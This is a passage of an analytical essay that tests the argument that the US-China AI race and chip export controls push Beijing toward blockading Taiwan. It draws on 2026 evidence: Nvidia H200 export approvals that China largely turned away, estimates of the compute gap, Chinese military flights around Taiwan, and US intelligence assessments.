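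There is also evidence that Beijing takes AGI seriously. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* described AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning, citing a research institute for general AI that opened in 2020 with backing from Beijing's city government and the science ministry. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in autumn 2025 that the industry regarded AGI as "a matter of certainty" and a step towards superintelligence, according to a newsletter reproduced on the website Personal Learnings. Yan Junjie, who founded the AI company MiniMax, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2026. Senior officials have therefore probably heard the case for AGI, but executives' predictions are weak evidence of what the Politburo believes.

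China's leaders put more emphasis on AI in 2026. In January Xi called it "epoch-making", as Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reported. In March the new five-year plan became the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). But the 140-page plan only mentions exploring paths towards AGI, in less than half a sentence. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* said that the Chinese term for AGI had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

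By July Xi sounded more worried. He told scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" (Trivium China, *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, 2026). Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how humans could get along with thinking machines (Ma, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). An expert in DigiChina's *Forum* noted that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" of AI specifically. Xi also warned against "new historical injustices". Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) linked the phrase to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

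That last remark comes closest to the fear the argument requires, but none of these statements shows that Xi expects AGI within a few years or thinks the United States could win permanently. His private views may differ, and they could change quickly if American models improved dramatically.

Even if Xi did expect AGI soon, he might not want to stop it. Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", content to let American companies build AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. It would then want to spy on American labs, and an attack would be counterproductive.

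He might also doubt that AGI would be decisive. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or block every way of delivering a bomb. China could therefore still resist conquest and most coercion. Fearon is probably right, but leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller emphasises, and they may not wait to find out whether AGI is decisive. Rendall and colleagues, who are sceptical about preventive war over AI, nonetheless point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

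### Cheaper ways to narrow the gap

China can narrow the gap in many ways that are less dangerous than a blockade. It can smuggle chips, steal models, sabotage data centres through cyberattacks, or improve its own chips. It can restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, as it did in 2025. Mueller observes that covert attacks are especially hard to deter, because an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. American policy can also change without a war, possibly through bargaining. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

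Powers-Riggs and Bresnick reply that these options have limits. Even sophisticated smuggling can't easily replace the supply that the controls cut off. Chinese chips are less efficient, and Chinese factories struggle to make them in quantity without the best machines. China's leverage from rare earths may also fade. Thompson was more optimistic about China's prospects. Memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between the memory and the processor) is often the main limit when companies run AI models, and Chinese manufacturers can improve it without smaller transistors. China can also compensate for inefficient chips by building more data centres and power stations.

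A blockade would be a strange choice while any of these methods is working. The argument therefore applies mainly to a future in which most of them have failed and Beijing knows it. That is a much narrower claim than saying the controls are pushing China towards war now.

### Who would lose more computing power

A war would also cut off the chips that China still gets from Taiwan. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its advantage. It would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. American companies would still have TSMC's Arizona plant, whatever Intel could produce, and a larger existing stock of chips. But a blockade of Taiwan would do little harm to factories in mainland China, and the United States would find it hard to stop their production without bombing them. The author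 is unsure which country would come out ahead, and thinks it depends on how fast each could expand its own production.

Expanding chip production would be slow for the United States. Defense Priorities cites an industry estimate that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

A cut-off would leave existing American chips running, so the damage would depend on how fast the supply was growing. Suppose that America's computing power doubles every year (again an invented figure). Three-quarters of what it would have in two years doesn't exist yet, so a cut-off now would prevent a great deal of growth. At best, this would stop the gap from widening without putting China ahead, and Beijing would have to consider that worth a war.

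### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that a blockade would hurt American AI less once Arizona can do all the chipmaking that Taiwan does. But several other trends give Beijing reasons to wait. For example, as China's own chip industry improves, it would lose fewer chips in a war. Defense Priorities argues that if the loss of Taiwan's chips can deter Beijing at all, Beijing will probably wait until it can do without them. If Beijing is willing to accept the far greater harm of a war with the United States, losing the chips is unlikely to stop it.

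American chip factories may also make Taiwan easier to take, because the United States may be less willing to fight for the island if it depends less on Taiwanese chips. The plants in Arizona give China a reason to hurry only if it cares more about slowing American AI than about taking Taiwan as easily as possible. It probably doesn't, since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves rank China's political motives first.

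### A war about something else

Defense Priorities argues that the American military build-up is creating a different closing window. Strengthening forces in the western Pacific takes years, and Beijing can watch it happen. If China's chances look worse at the end of the build-up than at the beginning, it has a reason to attack early. The paper urges Washington to avoid major build-ups, high-level visits and an explicit promise to defend Taiwan. It treats the competition over technology as a separate matter that need not lead to war.

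This explanation doesn't depend on beliefs about AGI. Military planners can count ships and missiles, but they can only guess when a rival might build superintelligence. A military build-up therefore seems more likely to frighten Beijing than a chip shortage. But once the new forces were in place, they would make an attack more damaging for China, so the added danger is mostly temporary.

China might also move on Taiwan before AI becomes an important consideration for either government. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points to China's landing barges and its exercises with civilian ferries. It also says China's leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. When it was written, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The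 author thought the 22% figure was a bit high.

Such a war would be consistent with the Lawfare argument but wouldn't confirm it, because Beijing has had reasons to want Taiwan since 1949. Chips could still become important after the fighting began. Mueller thinks either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. The forum post suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or give China access to TSMC's technology, as part of a settlement.

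## 2026: how the argument compares with events

If the AI race is giving Beijing a new reason to act against Taiwan, we would expect China to put more pressure on the island as American AI improves, as the chip controls hurt China more, and as TSMC's Arizona plants get closer to replacing its Taiwanese ones. This pattern was hard to look for in 2026 because Washington loosened the controls, Trump and Xi met three times, and Beijing rejected many of the chips that the argument assumes it badly wants.

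### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing turned away

In December 2025 the Trump administration began to approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 and belongs to the generation before Blackwell. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security ended its effective presumption of denial for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began to review applications case by case. Applicants had to show that the sale wouldn't reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer had screening procedures, and that the chips had been independently tested in the United States. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May the Bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. The Information's *U.S.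 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" of these chips had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing was blocking imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That meant sending the chips to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China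 in its third quarter. In November it told analysts that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese regulators are also considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign factories, including TSMC's, to make their own advanced chips. Sherry Hsiao describes the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September.

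This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close and will be decisive, because a government that believed this would want every chip it could get, whoever made it. Beijing seems more worried about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off again, and it probably also wants to keep customers for Huawei. A government preparing for war over Taiwan would also want its companies to stop relying on TSMC first, but China has pursued self-reliance in chips for many years, so the proposal isn't much evidence of such preparation.

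### The gap in computing power

The United States is far ahead in computing power, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from CSIS, where Powers-Riggs works, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That count understates the gap because the American chips are better on average, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI, the research group that published *Geopolitics of AI*, instead estimates computing power using customs records.

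| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, end of 2025 (projected) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | CSIS |
| Share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power produced in 2026 (Nvidia = 100) | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: under 4 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of one large data centre (Colossus 2 = 100) | Colossus 2, Tennessee: 100 | Huawei's Horinger site: 7 | Epoch AI |

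Huawei's main problem is that it can't get enough of the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, and the controls limit its access to foreign supplies. Without those supplies, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

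Imports would make a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. China therefore had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s, and the 879,000 approved chips would have added at least 40%. The $2.4 billion of actual sales added about 4%, or 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

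The CSIS paper argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading lab. It predicted that China could match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. The largest American clusters have since grown beyond that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and Colossus 2 at more than a million. The CSIS paper also predicted that China's mix of smuggled, weakened and home-made chips would stop being enough once a single model needed millions of chips, and this part of the forecast looks more accurate.

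The hardware gap is widening, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected, but the gap between the models isn't clearly widening with it. Hsiao writes that Chinese companies appear to have narrowed the model gap since May, and that the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI in July rattled Washington and Wall Street. Some of this progress may come from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), which can't put China ahead. Still, Chinese leaders who judge the race by its products have little reason to think they are losing it permanently.

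### What still comes from Taiwan

*Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten US plants. Trump says he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

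For now, dependence on Taiwan is nearly as great as it was in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Hsiao notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Packaging is also still a bottleneck, because the packaging plant in Arizona isn't due to open until 2027 or 2028.

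A blockade in 2026 would have done about as much damage to American AI as one in 2025, so Beijing had little reason to hurry on that account. If the prospect of a blockade doing less damage later does affect its plans, the effect should be strongest in 2027 and 2028, when chip packaging in the United States is about to start, so those years should test the argument better than 2026.

China also still has a lot to lose. Epoch AI traced chips through the trade between industries and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as the United States. This agrees with the earlier estimates from Bloomberg Economics and McKinsey, and suggests that four years of controls have not removed the silicon shield for China's economy as a whole.

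### Aircraft and ships around the island

Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 flights by Chinese military aircraft around the island in November 2026, the most in any month of the year (Connell 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). The ministry also recorded the year's busiest day, with 49 aircraft on 2 November, and the year's highest monthly average for naval ships, at 7.67 a day.

But there were far fewer flights than in earlier years. The November total was 27% lower than in November 2025 and 30% lower than in November 2024. Flights averaged about 233 a month over the first eleven months of 2026 with no steady trend, going from 270 in January to 173 in August and 294 in November. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* records two large named exercises around Taiwan that year, and a small year-on-year drop in activity later in the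 year. The decline therefore seems to have started before Washington approved the H200, so the looser controls can't be its original cause.

The autumn surge alarmed many people because it extended beyond Taiwan. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said on 10 November that a Chinese aircraft carrier group had practised keeping other forces out of part of the Western Pacific. Yang (2026) concluded in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

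Coast guard activity is a better guide to a possible quarantine than air force activity, because the coast guard would inspect the ships. Connell counts 72 Chinese coast guard incursions by the end of November. Four of that month's six were in restricted waters around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island just off the Chinese coast. The other two were "law-enforcement" patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone east of the main island, where the coast guard could one day stop merchant ships. These patrols are useful practice for a quarantine, whatever China's reason for imposing one.

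The flights did seem to follow the political calendar. They averaged four a day in the week around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which Trump attended, and there were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

### What the leaders said

Xi warned Trump in Beijing in May that their countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan "improperly". When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to the Chinese state media account in ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). He also presented AI as an area for cooperation and wanted the two countries to communicate more on safety so that AI always stays under human control, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported.

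Trump has been accommodating toward Beijing. Chinese state media reported that he told Xi the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Since January he has also held up a $14 billion package of missiles and air defences for Taiwan, which he has called a possible "negotiating chip". This raises *W*, the value of waiting in the previous section's inequality, because Beijing has less reason to use force while it can hope to get concessions by talking.

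No Chinese official statement or document from 2026 appears to tie military action against Taiwan to AI or chips. The closest statement is still a 2022 speech about sanctions by the economist Chen Wenling. This absence is only weak evidence against the argument, because Beijing presents Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and admitting to a motive like slowing American AI would undermine that case abroad. But it does mean that the argument rests on inferences about Chinese thinking that Chinese leaders have not confirmed.

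### Whether Beijing plans to invade

In March the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) published the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. The agencies judged that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. They expected it to spend 2026 preparing for eventual unification short of war. They also wrote that Chinese officials know an invasion would be extremely difficult and could easily fail, especially if the United States intervened.

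The agencies name some factors Beijing would weigh before using force: its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and actions, and whether the United States would fight. AI and chips aren't among them, and the agencies' discussion of Taiwan mentions semiconductors only as something a war would disrupt. The list isn't meant to be complete, though, and the agencies also think Beijing sees the United States as using Taiwan "to undermine China's rise", a fear that could include technology.

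News reports contrasted this judgement with the Pentagon's view in December 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take it by "brute force" (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). The two judgements are compatible, because China can prepare to invade without having decided to. *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (Saxena, 2026) likewise calls 2027 a capability milestone and not a date for a campaign.

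Critics had stronger objections to the assessment. The public version did not explain its reasoning, and it appeared while Trump was taking a softer line with Beijing, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted. Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the judgement was wrong. Kowalewski (2026), in *Washington’s China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*, objected that the assessment considers only an amphibious assault. That is a serious gap for the argument about AI, because a government that wanted to cut off America's chip supply would find a blockade or a quarantine easier than a landing.

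Forecasts of an invasion and of a blockade should therefore be kept separate. The agencies' judgement on an invasion covers 2027 and includes no probability. It fits badly with the 22% chance that the prediction market Manifold once gave for an invasion by the end of that year. The best recent judgement on a total blockade is probably from Bloomberg Economics, which in 2026 considered one unlikely over the next five years. Neither judgement covers a quarantine, the easiest of the three to start and call off.

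### Uses and dangers of American dependence

Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before large language models existed. She points out that Xi is making Chinese companies do without TSMC's factories, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted the factories. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture them, but a weak one against the idea of a blockade, which would work because American AI depends on the factories.

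She proposes that Washington use this dependence to make the "business case" for stability in the strait, both at home and with Beijing. This seems sensible at home, but making the case to Beijing is in tension with her own view that Beijing wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit. A government with that aim may hear the business case and still act for other reasons.

Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities fears that the same dependence will pull the United States into a war, a danger he calls the "silicon trap". He says TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" intended to make Washington defend Taiwan, and he insists that protecting chip factories can't justify fighting a nuclear power. The trap and the silicon shield both depend on the possibility that the United States would fight over chips. If Washington announced that it never would, it would be less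 likely to be drawn into a war, but Beijing would have less to fear from blockading Taiwan.

Goldstein's worry about Arizona also seems to apply mainly to the next few years, until the plants there can work without Taiwan.

*How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan's hope that advanced chips and drone swarms will deter Beijing, and the political and commercial hurdles to this plan. Drones have an advantage over chips as a deterrent because they make an invasion harder whether or not Beijing cares about its economy. They would be less useful against Chinese coast guard inspections, where shooting first would make Taiwan look like the aggressor.

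### How much one year can show

The absence of an attack is very weak evidence about whether the risk rose. Suppose the yearly chance of an invasion or blockade is 1% if the AI race has no effect on it and 2% if the race has doubled it (both figures are invented). A year without an attack then has a probability of 99% in the first case and 98% in the second, so it would take about 68 such years to halve the odds that the argument is right. An attack would only double those odds, and Beijing has many other reasons to attack.

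Changes in military pressure are more informative because they can be measured every month. The drop in flights since 2024 counts somewhat against the argument, since American AI improved a great deal over the same period. But too much else changed for this to be strong evidence. Washington offered China better chips, which weakened one of the supposed causes of the danger. The two presidents were negotiating. The United States also went to war with Iran, which Beijing could have seen as either an opportunity or a warning.

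China's forces also continued to progress towards their 2027 goals despite purges of senior officers, according to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military* (2026) describes equipment for landing troops without a port and civilian ferries that can launch armoured vehicles. China spent years on this work, and much of it must have begun before its leaders had heard much about AGI. If pressure on Taiwan rises in 2027, better forces could explain it as easily as fear of American AI.

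Taiwanese politics could have the same effect. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of the 22 top local posts in November, up from five in 2022. In *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, Ha (2026) thinks this makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. A win would give Beijing a political reason to act in the same year that American chip packaging may begin.

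Events in a record like this can easily coincide by chance. November was the busiest month for Chinese aircraft, and Nvidia said that same month that it had stopped selling to China. But 111 of the month's 294 flights took place in its first four days, almost two weeks before Nvidia's announcement.
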